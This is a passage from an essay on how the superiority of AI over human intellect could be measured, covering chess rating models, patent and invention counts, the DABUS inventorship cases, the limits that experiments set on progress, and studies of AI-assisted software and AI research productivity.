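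*P* = 1 / (1 + *s*ⱼ/*s*ᵢ) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400))

This is Elo's formula with *d* = *R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ. Ten times the strength equals 400 more rating points. The models differ slightly over draws, which Elo counts as half a win and the basic Bradley–Terry model leaves out.

Adding 500 points to every player's rating changes none of the predicted probabilities, so ratings measure only the gaps between players and have no natural zero. They are more informative than an order of finish because they show how large a lead is in terms of results. A 400-point lead gives a beginner the same odds against a worse beginner as it gives one engine against another, but nobody can say whether the two leads take the same amount of extra intelligence.

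The model also assumes that one number can describe each player's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can describe all three results, though the calculation will still produce ratings. Such cycles are uncommon in chess. If intelligence has as many dimensions as Kelly thinks, there is less reason to expect them to be uncommon in contests that mix many kinds of task.

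### Today's engines and today's champions

Magnus Carlsen led FIDE's list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. A 12-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.517 per game, so the three were nearly level.

Engines have much higher ratings than human players, but the figure depends on the list. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it at 4093 in Fischer Random, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3829 in Chess324, another shuffled variant. On the day of Banks's post, Stockfish (2026) released version 19, which its developers measured at up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

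Subtracting Carlsen's rating from the engine's is not a sound way to predict his score against it, even apart from the different forms of chess. With the figure of 3612, the engine's lead is 808 points, which predicts that he would score about 1 point in 106 games. With 4093, the prediction is about 1 in 1,670. But the rating lists have different starting points, and engines and people rarely play each other. Chess Engines Diary (2026), for instance, fixes an engine called Critter 1.6a at 3050 and calculates the other ratings from there. CCRL (2026) calculated its Fischer Random ratings in February from 808,907 games by 562 programs, whereas FIDE's ratings come from games between people.

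The best engines are certainly better than Carlsen, but it is quite uncertain by how many rating points. More games between people and top engines wouldn't help much to measure the gap, since the people would lose nearly all of them. A tester could instead match grandmasters with old or weakened engines that they sometimes beat, and then match those engines with stronger ones. Errors would add up with each step, though, and a deliberately weakened engine may make mistakes that no human player of the same rating would. Ratings also depend on hardware and time limits.

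Games between engines can reveal differences in strength that no spectator would notice. A lead of 44 rating points means an expected score of only 56%. If about 60% of games end in draws, it takes roughly a hundred games to see such a lead clearly. That draw rate is realistic, since 64.5% of the 243,600 games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) were draws.

Even chess results have a limit as a test of superiority, though it is well above human ability. At the top of Banks's Fischer Random list, an engine called Reckless had 4101 points and Stockfish 18 had 4093, with margins of error of 8 and 9. Each had played more than 5,800 games, but the gap was still too small to show which was better. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most strong players suspect, then engines close to perfection will draw nearly every game and their ratings will bunch together.

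### Work that has no winner

People could recognise superior play in chess and Go because the games have fixed rules, a decisive result that needs no judge, and plenty of opponents at every level. Most intellectual work lacks at least one of these features, and Manheim doubts that this way of recognising superiority works outside competition.

The better lawyer may lose a lawsuit because they have the worse case. Chess engine testers face a similar problem when an opening favours one side, so they play each opening twice, with the engines swapping sides. Nobody can rerun a trial with the lawyers swapped and the same jury unaware of the first trial. Detecting a modest lead in chess took a hundred games, and a government cannot try a hundred economic policies on the same country in the same year.

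People can judge some work without an opponent by counting its outcomes. Manheim's example is self-driving cars, which he says already have fewer accidents than human drivers. But the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody finds out whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. He also worries that doctors might reject a better treatment suggestion before it had any outcome to count.

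Where there is no outcome to count, a tester can still pick winners by asking people to vote. Suppose a thousand readers compare economic plans two at a time and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model can turn their votes into ratings with margins of error, in a table that looks just like a chess rating list, but these ratings measure how much the plans appeal to the readers. If the Go commentators had voted on move 37 when AlphaGo played it, the move would probably have lost to a more ordinary one. More votes would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the mistake. Ratings that come from questions written by AI models also depend on who decides the winner.

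Hassabis wants evidence that no match could supply. He thinks true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for it. Ratings could help measure depth, since a deep game has many levels of skill between a beginner and the best player. To judge elegance, he would need people's opinions, and they might have to play the game for years before their opinions were worth much.

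## Counting useful inventions or patents per year

People can check whether some inventions work without understanding how they were designed. For example, an examiner who can't follow how a machine designed a water filter can still test whether it removes arsenic. So one way to assess work that has no winner is to count the useful inventions a system produces in a year and compare the total with what people produce. This output-based test judges a system by what it makes over time, so nobody has to write questions or an answer key. It also has no maximum score, so the count can keep rising however far the system gets ahead of people.

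The idea came up in 2014 in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One comment described the difficulty of putting numbers on intelligence. If one computer calculates twice as many square roots as another in the same time, it could be called twice as smart, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. A participant suggested that perhaps people should measure productivity instead, by counting desirable or economically useful products.

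Another participant objected to using economic success as the measure because it would leave out beauty and how interesting ideas are, and because professional sport earns a great deal of money without much intellectual achievement. An economy transformed by superintelligence might also be too different from ours for the measure to make sense.

The complaint about sport is a good objection to counting money, and to using national income, which *SRG 4*, the group's guide to an earlier chapter, raised as a possible measure of how intelligent groups of people are. It is a weaker objection to counting inventions, since a football league can earn billions without inventing anything. But somebody still has to decide which inventions are useful, and if buyers decide, the test measures what buyers want.

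### What to divide the count by

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system for a year. The copies file 20,000 patent applications. Patent offices grant 30% of them, or 6,000, and businesses use 5% of those patents. The system has then produced 300 useful inventions, far more than any person does in a year.

But that is only 0.03 inventions per copy per year. A human inventor who comes up with one useful invention in ten years averages 0.1 per year, more than three times as many.

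Comparing the cost per useful invention can reverse the result again. If each copy costs $5,000 a year to run, the company spends $50 million, or about $167,000 per useful invention. If the human inventor costs $200,000 a year, each of their useful inventions costs $2 million. Each copy still produces fewer useful inventions than the human, but the system's inventions cost about a twelfth as much.

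All three figures are correct. Someone who wants to know what the company could do with the system needs the total, and an investor needs the cost. None of them shows that the system thinks better than people do, because 10,000 mediocre inventors would also produce more inventions than one brilliant inventor. To show that, the tester would have to look among the 300 for something that capable people had tried and failed to invent.

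One advantage of the count over a chess rating is that it has a real zero, so 300 inventions are twice as many as 150. But twice the inventions doesn't mean twice the intelligence, because a company can double its count by renting twice as many computers, without any copy of its AI becoming more intelligent.

Chance also matters when the numbers are small. If useful inventions turn up at random at these rates, a single copy has a 97% chance of producing none in a year, and the human inventor has a 90% chance. In a one-year contest, most likely neither would produce any. With 1,000 of each, the expected totals are 30 for the copies and 100 for the humans, a clear difference.

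### Real inventors and real patents

The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2026), counted a record 3.9 million patent applications worldwide in 2025, 6% more than the year before. Applicants in China filed 1.9 million of them, those in the United States 489,766 and those in Japan 466,301, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). Our imaginary system's 20,000 applications would be about half a percent of the world total, hardly noticeable against the output of humanity as a whole.

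The world total of patent applications overstates the number of inventions, because a company that wants protection in several countries often files in each of them. A fair comparison between people and machines would count all applications for the same invention as one.

The share of patents that anyone uses is harder to establish. In 2007 Paola Giuri and colleagues published a survey of the inventors behind about 9,000 European patents. Nearly two thirds of the patents were in use, if use includes licensing them to other companies. The example assumed 5%, and the difference could decide which side wins. With 64% of its patents in use, the system would have 3,840 useful inventions, or 0.38 per copy, almost four times the human inventor's total. The human's total might also rise under the looser definition, so applying it to only one side could produce almost any result.

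Human inventors also differ greatly in how many patents they produce. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who had published *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². Francis Narin and Anthony Breitzman found a similarly lopsided pattern among inventors at semiconductor companies in the 1990s. If patents followed Lotka's formula exactly, for every 100 people with one patent there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

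Thomas Edison had 1,093 US patents, or about 18 for each year of his career, while the typical inventor has one or two in a lifetime. A machine that gets one patent a year therefore looks superhuman compared with the typical inventor but feeble compared with Edison. Edison also ran a laboratory full of assistants, so his total is partly the output of an organisation.

### Patents as a stand-in for inventions

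Patents are an appealing way to count inventions because an examiner has already reviewed each one. dpa-AFX's *Deutschland auf Platz fünf bei Patenten* quotes the German justice ministry's definition, under which a patentable invention must be new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial application. That is a stricter test than a company's own claim to have invented something.

A patent does not show that an invention is any good. *How Do You Measure Progress?*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye by a patent holder who has read at least hundreds of applications, suggests that patents show what people are interested enough to invest in, but are a poor guide to progress.

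Companies also patent inventions for reasons that have little to do with using them. Giuri and colleagues found that owners held nearly a fifth of the patents in their survey mainly to block competitors. In 2001, Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis reported that semiconductor companies had filed far more patents from the mid-1980s, even though they considered patents one of the less effective ways to profit from research. A large portfolio gave them something to bargain with when a rival threatened to sue.

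A patent count leaves out many important inventions. CERN, for example, put the World Wide Web's software in the public domain in 1993, and companies keep some processes secret. Nobody can patent a scientific theory, so Albert Einstein's count would leave out relativity but include a refrigerator he designed with Leo Szilard that never went on sale.

Economists have tried to improve the count by weighting each patent. One method weights patents by citations, on the theory that later patents will cite an important one more often. Manuel Trajtenberg tested this in 1990 on CT scanners, where he could estimate how much each improvement had benefited users. The simple number of patents had little relationship with those benefits, but the citation-weighted number correlated well with them. In 2017, Leonid Kogan and colleagues published another method, which values a patent by how much its owner's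 share price moves in the days after the grant.

Either weighting would improve on a plain count, but neither was designed for machine inventors. Citations take years to accumulate, and a system that wrote thousands of applications could inflate its score by citing its own earlier ones. Share prices reflect the size of the market, so a slightly better phone screen may be worth more than an ingenious treatment for a rare disease.

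Even a perfect count of working inventions would not measure how much they matter. IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity* compares the author's lifetime with that of a grandmother who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electricity, telephones, radio, aeroplanes and antibiotics come into use, and the author thinks the inventions since then have made much less difference. That is one person's impression, and the internet is a possible counterexample. But the comparison shows why a machine with 300 useful inventions might have helped people less than a person with one.

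### What happens when people aim for a high count

A number can be a good measure until people are rewarded for raising it. Then they find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with what it was supposed to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975.

Local governments in China used to pay people to file patents, which encouraged large numbers of low-quality applications. In 2021 China's patent office ordered filing subsidies to end within months and subsidies for granted patents to end by 2025. Applications from China still reached 1.9 million in 2025, so subsidies can't fully explain the high total, but the growth over those years isn't a direct measure of Chinese inventiveness.

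An AI company that wanted to advertise its system as superhuman would have the same incentive and better tools. It could split one invention into ten applications, choose fields where patents are easy to get, and have a subsidiary nominally use the results.

AI may already be inflating the figures without any such plan. dpa-AFX reports that some patent offices are seeing more applications from individuals, with growing signs that AI helped to write them. WIPO says the rise in filings may reflect wider access to the patent system and not necessarily more investment in innovation. If so, the human baseline has risen partly because AI has made the paperwork easier.

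The inventive step requirement causes a subtler problem, because an invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. If skilled people routinely use AI, and any of them could have got the same design from it in an afternoon, the design is arguably obvious and nobody should get a patent on it. Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious*, expects that machines could make obviousness useless as a standard and so end patents in their present form.

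A patent office that followed this reasoning would raise its standard for granting patents each time the available machines improved. The number of patents might then fall as machines became better at inventing. The count would measure inventions relative to the tools everyone else had that year, even though it appears to use a fixed standard.

Counting useful inventions outside the patent system avoids some of these problems, but the tester has to do the work that patent offices now do. A sensible version would set the rules before the year starts. It might count an invention only if customers with no connection to the developer were still paying for it a year later, treat minor variants as one invention, and give a team of people the same budget and problems for comparison. The developer could still game such a test, but would have to fool paying customers.

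### Why patent registers can't show what machines invent

Someone who ignored all these problems and searched the world's patent registers for inventions by AI would find almost none, because the law limits who can be an inventor.

Much of that law comes from a campaign by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who says that his system DABUS independently came up with two inventions. One is a food container with a fractal surface, which helps with insulation and stacking, and the other is a flashing light for attracting attention in emergencies. In 2019 he filed two US patent applications that named DABUS as the sole inventor. He argued that he had not helped conceive either invention, so naming himself would be a false statement to the government. *AI-Generated Inventions* (2024) notes that the law professor Ryan Abbott, who had argued for recognising machines as inventors, led the team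 behind the filings.

R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* describes how the applications fared:

- The US patent office refused them on the grounds that conception is a mental act, and machines have no minds.
- The European Patent Office, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan also refused.
- South Africa granted a patent, but it did so without examining whether the invention deserved one.
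- A German court accepted a compromise that names Thaler as the inventor and adds that he "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention".

In March 2026 Japan's Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal, according to The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026). The patent office had asked him to name a person as the inventor, and he had refused. A lower court had said that the law did not anticipate how fast AI would develop, and that society would have to discuss whether AI inventions should get patents.

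South Africa lists DABUS as the container's inventor, Germany lists a person with a note about DABUS, and the United States has granted no patent on it. The offices that refused the applications objected to naming a machine as the inventor and did not judge the container itself. South Africa's patent is no evidence that DABUS invented anything, since nobody there checked. Most of the evidence that the machine worked alone comes from Thaler, who has spent years trying to establish that it did.

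The US patent office's November 2025 guidance recognises only people as inventors, even when AI plays a significant role, and treats AI as a tool comparable to a laboratory instrument (Mondaq, *The Final Word?*). The test is still whether a person conceived the invention. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) describes similar requirements in Europe and India. In Switzerland, a court indicated in June 2025 that a person might qualify as an inventor by supplying training data, shaping the AI's processing and recognising that the result was patentable.

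These rules may be reasonable ways to decide who owns what, but they work very badly for measurement. A company whose AI did nearly all the work has a strong incentive to find an employee who did enough to count as the inventor, and to say little about the machine. Thaler lost his applications because he insisted on crediting the machine. The doubt about who or what contributed is large enough to affect prices, and Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers of AI-assisted inventions should treat it as a separate risk.

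Published totals of "AI patents" don't show how many inventions AI systems have made. For example, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports on a count of patents for AI technology, such as software agents, all of which people may have invented.

Even that easier count depends heavily on definitions. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019. The narrowest, based on keywords, found 54,000, and the patent office's own method found 595,000. Of the 732,000 patents found by at least one method, only 1.37% were found by all four. These methods could draw on the public text of every patent. Agreeing on which patents were invented by AI will be much harder, because the evidence for that is in private chat logs and laboratory notebooks.

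Abbott offered the US patent office a usable definition. An invention is AI-generated if a person who did what the AI did would legally be the inventor. This lets a tester separate what the machine did from what the law allows. Someone would still have to reconstruct how each invention came about. That is practical for a planned test that records every exchange between people and the system, but hopeless for 3.9 million applications.

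### Koza's human-competitive machines

The computer scientist John Koza found a way to use patents that avoids the problem of the inventor's name. He worked on genetic programming, a method loosely modelled on evolution. To design an electrical filter, for example, the program starts with many random circuits. A simulator scores each one by how closely it does what the user wants. The program keeps the better circuits, swaps parts between them, makes some random changes and scores the new generation. After enough generations, the process may produce a good circuit that nobody designed.

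Koza and his colleagues preferred not to rely on the opinion of AI researchers to judge whether a result was impressive, so they drew up eight criteria, any one of which would make a result "human-competitive". Under the best-known criterion, a machine's result qualifies if it matches or improves on a previously patented invention, or if it would be patentable today as a new invention. Other criteria include being as good as a result that a scientific journal had accepted as new, and holding its own in a regulated competition with people.

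*Genetic Programming IV* (2003) listed 36 human-competitive results. Fifteen duplicated or infringed inventions patented in the 20th century, six duplicated or infringed inventions patented after 2000, and two were new inventions described as patentable. In 2005 the US patent office gave Koza and two colleagues a patent on improved controllers, devices that keep something such as temperature or motor speed at a chosen setting.

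One advantage of testing a machine against old patents is that the officials who granted them judged the inventions years earlier, without knowing that anyone would compare them with a machine's work. Koza's program also couldn't have copied the patented designs, since it started from random circuits and had no access to the patents. A modern language model might copy them, because its training data may well include the patents.

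The criterion sets a fairly low bar, though, because a machine only has to match something that one person or team once invented. The 36 successes show that the method reached the human range in some kinds of engineering, but not whether or how far it exceeded that range. People also did a lot of the work by choosing the problems, supplying the components and writing the formula for scoring each circuit. Specifying exactly what a good filter does is a large part of inventing one.

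Koza's results are also the best evidence against reading too much into an invention count. Genetic programming could produce things worth patenting by trying enormous numbers of possibilities, but it could not hold a conversation or plan a holiday, and nobody thought it was generally intelligent. Abbott believes that machines have generated patentable inventions for at least two decades, and that the US patent office may have granted patents on some of them as early as 1998. If he's right, machines scored above zero on this test long before anyone thought they rivalled the human mind. A fast search with a good simulator could explain a high count in one field much more easily than a high count across medicine, materials, software and agriculture.

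### If good ideas are getting harder to find

An inventor's count depends on what is left to invent. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple equation:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy had halved about every 13 years.

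If that rate held for inventions, our hypothetical system with 300 useful inventions this year would produce about 150 a year in 13 years' time and 75 a year in 26, without becoming any less able. An examiner who compared its results with Edison's would penalise it for working at a later date. A fairer comparison is with people working on the same kinds of problem in the same year.

That correction can also fail, because if machines quickly take all the easier inventions, human inventors will be left with the hard ones and their count will drop. The machines' lead would then grow even if they had stopped improving. Giving people and machines separate copies of the same set of problems would prevent this, at least for inventions that both can develop without publishing.

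The 2014 reading group debated a steeper decline. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported counting advances in four lists of significant discoveries and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The participant blamed the way science is organised, arguing that researchers have too little time to read for the scientific community to absorb most of what it produces.

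Others thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist described working on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved putting a flake on a surface and attaching wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers, wiring them precisely and destroying the surface underneath. The physicist also questioned whether science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, as the other explanation seemed to imply it would.

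The graphene story makes it plausible that each experiment gets harder, but it comes from one small field. The figure of 1,000 to 10,000 is weaker evidence, because the participant guessed the growth in the number of scientists from the growth in the number of journals. The way the lists are made may also produce the decline. A historian who picks about ten great discoveries from each decade will list ten for the 1820s and ten for the 1990s, however many there really were. Since there were far more scientists in the 1990s, the number of discoveries per scientist will then fall sharply.

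Fixed-length lists would be an even worse problem when testing a superintelligence. If a system made 1,000 discoveries in a decade, each as important as the structure of DNA, a list with room for ten would miss 990 of them. Prizes, textbooks and experts' attention are limited in similar ways. So even a test with no maximum score can be limited by how many discoveries people are able to notice.

### A clever machine in an unchanged world

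The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that machines smarter than people are already here, though their abilities are uneven, and he finds it striking that the world has changed so little. A 2026 commentary in Asia Times quotes a similar view from Clifford Sosin, who says anyone can test this by talking to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour, then talking to their ten smartest friends, and deciding who is smarter.

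Sosin's test relies on personal impressions, which proved a weak guide even to other people's intelligence. An invention count is much better evidence of what a system can do for the world, but it would be a poor early warning. A useful invention needs prototypes, trials, factories and customers as well as a good idea, so a system could be far ahead of every human inventor for some time before its count reflected that.

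## How experiments and prototypes slow measured output

A chemist who designs a paint to last twenty years outdoors has to make some and see how it weathers. Strong lamps and heat can age a sample in months, but the result is useful only if people already know from older paints how months under the lamps compare with years in the sun. A machine that designed the same paint in a second would still have to wait for the test.

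### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

"Thinkism" is Kevin Kelly's word for the belief that a mind can solve any problem just by thinking about it well enough. In *Thinkism*, a late-2008 essay in The Technium, he imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was responding to a scenario in which an AI works out in a few hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. More data would have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing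 new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly thinks simulation helps less than it seems to. In a later essay on The Technium, he argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. People also have to check a simulation against its subject, which takes as long as the real process takes.

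Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* described other delays. Engineers run some components for days or months before they trust them. Doctors have to follow patients for years to learn all of a drug's effects. A superintelligence would still have to wait for an event in space that happens once a decade.

Kelly accepts that a machine could be smarter than people and would speed up science, but he denies that results would follow at once. If he's right, we can infer little about how well the machine thinks from a lack of results in the early years.

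### How better thinking can replace experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that the number of experiments a discovery needs depends on who is doing the thinking. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

The reply supports this with inventions that people could apparently have made much earlier. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight with a person on board was in 1783. People have made lenses for at least 2,700 years, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 17th century. These inventions probably look easier in hindsight than they were. Enough fine cloth for a balloon would have cost a Roman a fortune, and ancient glass was poor. But materials probably don't explain the whole delay.

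*Think Twice* also suggests running experiments side by side, and describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This saves a great deal of time when the tests don't depend on one another's results, but it doesn't shorten any single test, so 1,536 ten-year trials that start together still take ten years.

Even on this reply, people must check simulations against reality, but they need to check each part only once. Engineers don't rediscover the laws of mechanics each time they design a bridge. Protein folding, which featured in the scenario that Kelly mocked, has since provided evidence for both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed in 2020 that a program could predict the shapes of many proteins without new laboratory work, but it had learned to do so from structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years collecting.

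A weaker argument is *Think Twice*'s estimate that innovation during the Second World War ran at three or four times its earlier rate. Radar and jet engines were under development before the war. The causes the reply lists, such as military spending and more scientists, also have little to do with better thinking, so the example mostly shows that money can speed up inventions.

### A faster mind and a better one

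Suppose an inventor needs 10 prototypes to get something right. Each one takes 10 days of thought and 90 days of building and testing, so the invention takes 1,000 days.

A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster gets through each 10 days of thought in about 14 minutes, but it still needs 900 days of building and testing, so it saves only about a tenth of the total time. A machine that thinks at human speed but designs so well that it needs only 2 prototypes finishes in 200 days.

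In general, the time in days is

*T* = *n* × (*t*/*s* + *b*)

where *n* is the number of prototypes, *t* is the days of thought that a person would need for each, *s* is how many times faster than a person the inventor thinks, and *b* is the days of building and testing. However large *s* becomes, *T* never falls below *n* × *b*. Better thinking reduces *n*, which shortens everything.

Money can have the same effect. A person with ten workshops could spend 100 days on ten designs and send each to a workshop as she finishes it. The last test would end 90 days later. This works only if she can design each prototype without learning from the one before.

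| Inventor | Prototypes | Days per invention | Inventions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with one workshop | 10 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| Machine that thinks 1,000 times faster | 10 | 900 | 0.41 |
| Machine that designs better | 2 | 200 | 1.8 |
| Person with ten workshops | 10 | 190 | 1.9 |
| Machine that thinks faster and designs better | 2 | 180 | 2.0 |

An examiner who saw only the last column would think the person with ten workshops slightly more able than the machine that designs better. A thousandfold increase in speed raises the count by just 11%, which the examiner would barely notice. If inventions arrive at random at these rates, the examiner would need more than 600 from each inventor to see that difference clearly.

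Speed and quality are also hard to distinguish, because a fast thinker can do more thinking in the same time. If the faster machine used the full 10 days on each design, it could put in as much thought as a person does in 27 years. It might then need fewer prototypes and so look like a better designer. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant made a similar point about clinical trials. A cleverer statistical design looks like better quality, but researchers can get equally sound results from a cruder design by running more trials.

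Another participant suggested imagining a faster mind as an ordinary mind in a world where physics has slowed down. With physics ten times slower, crops and furnaces would take ten times as long, but email would hardly change. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, 90 days of testing would feel like 246 years.

### Slowing the machine or rationing its experiments

A tester could slow a machine to human speed to find out whether it thinks better or only faster. The machine whose only advantage is speed would then take 1,000 days, the same as the person, while the one that needs two prototypes would still take 200.

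Deciding what human speed means for a machine is difficult. The tester has to limit how much the machine computes, because a delay before the answer would only give it more time to compute. But nobody knows how much computing equals a day of human thought. A language model may write fifty pages of reasoning about a problem that an expert solves at a glance, then read a long book in seconds. Any single limit will therefore be too strict for some tasks and too generous for others.

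Slowing the machine also hides its speed, which people care about. If a machine could find the fault in a failing power grid in one second and an engineer needed twenty minutes, the machine would look no better than the engineer once it was slowed to the engineer's pace.

Another approach is to limit the number of experiments but let everyone think for as long as they like. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar by counting a player's actions and ignoring thinking time. Suppose each of a person's prototypes has a 10% chance of working and each of a machine's has a 50% chance, so the person needs 10 prototypes on average and the machine needs 2. If the tester sets 20 problems and allows two prototypes per problem, the person can expect to solve about 4 problems and the machine 15.

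The ration of prototypes has to be small, because with 20 per problem the person would solve about 18 of the 20 problems and the machine almost certainly all of them, so the ceiling effect would hide most of the machine's lead. These figures also assume that nobody learns from a failed prototype. Good designers learn a lot from failure, and a real test would reward them for it.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one experiment. A run of the robotic system could count as one experiment or as 1,536. A simulation could count as an experiment or as thought, and a machine that ran a million simulations would benefit enormously if they counted as thought. A fixed budget of money and laboratory time avoids some of these arguments, but the result then depends partly on skill at finding cheap equipment, which may be useful but isn't what the tester set out to measure.

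Limiting the number of experiments doesn't remove the advantage of speed either, because the fast machine can still put 27 years of thought into each design. The tester could give people more time, but nobody would stay in the test long enough to finish ten designs. To measure the quality of thought separately from its speed, the tester has to limit both thought and experiments, and can then infer little about what the machine could do without those limits. If people have already made the discovery used in the test, the tester could avoid the wait for experiments by supplying recorded results on request.

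### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Software has no physical prototypes, so it should show what happens when AI speeds up one stage of the work while people still do others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when such tools were less common.

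With all the tools they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced:

- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes
- 2.5 times as many pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project
- 1.5 times as many projects worked on
- 1.3 times as many releases of finished software

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. An examiner would therefore see a much larger gain by counting commits than by counting releases.

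Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, mainly the code review and release management that people still do. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At 0, extra AI output would be useless without more human effort, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

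A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. Output is then

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A machine that wrote perfect software instantly would therefore have little more measured output than one that was twice as productive, unless it also took over the reviewing.

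More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users haven't found them yet. The researchers also couldn't include software that companies write for their own use, and they warn that the figures may not apply to other industries. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so even careful matching can't entirely rule out that they were about to become busier anyway.

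When a draft can be released with little further work, a count of releases can overstate progress. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

### AI research at Anthropic

AI research needs experiments, but most of them run on computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI did all this research with a fixed amount of computing power. The available computing power would limit how many experiments could run at once, and training each new model could take months.

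Unlike a cell, a training run can become faster. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every six months. At that rate, an experiment that takes 64 days would take 4 days on the same computers two years later. The time saving disappears if researchers use it to run bigger experiments, as they often do. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes assigning computing budgets at random, which could help separate the effect of more computing power from that of better ideas.

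The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

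Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company could be progressing only twice as fast if its researchers finish their own work sooner but then wait for experiments to run.

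Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled what each researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

One comment on Kwa's calculation considers what would happen if other work were a strict bottleneck, with every piece of code needing a fixed amount of it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and coding then took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. Eight times as much code means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the code is padding or waste.

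Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster.

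Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging how much experiments slow the work. METR said it had seen no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

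METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a group of people. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A doubled pace is good evidence that AI is useful in research, but it doesn't show that the AI thinks better than the researchers, who told METR they use it mainly as an assistant.

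### AI-designed medicines in trials
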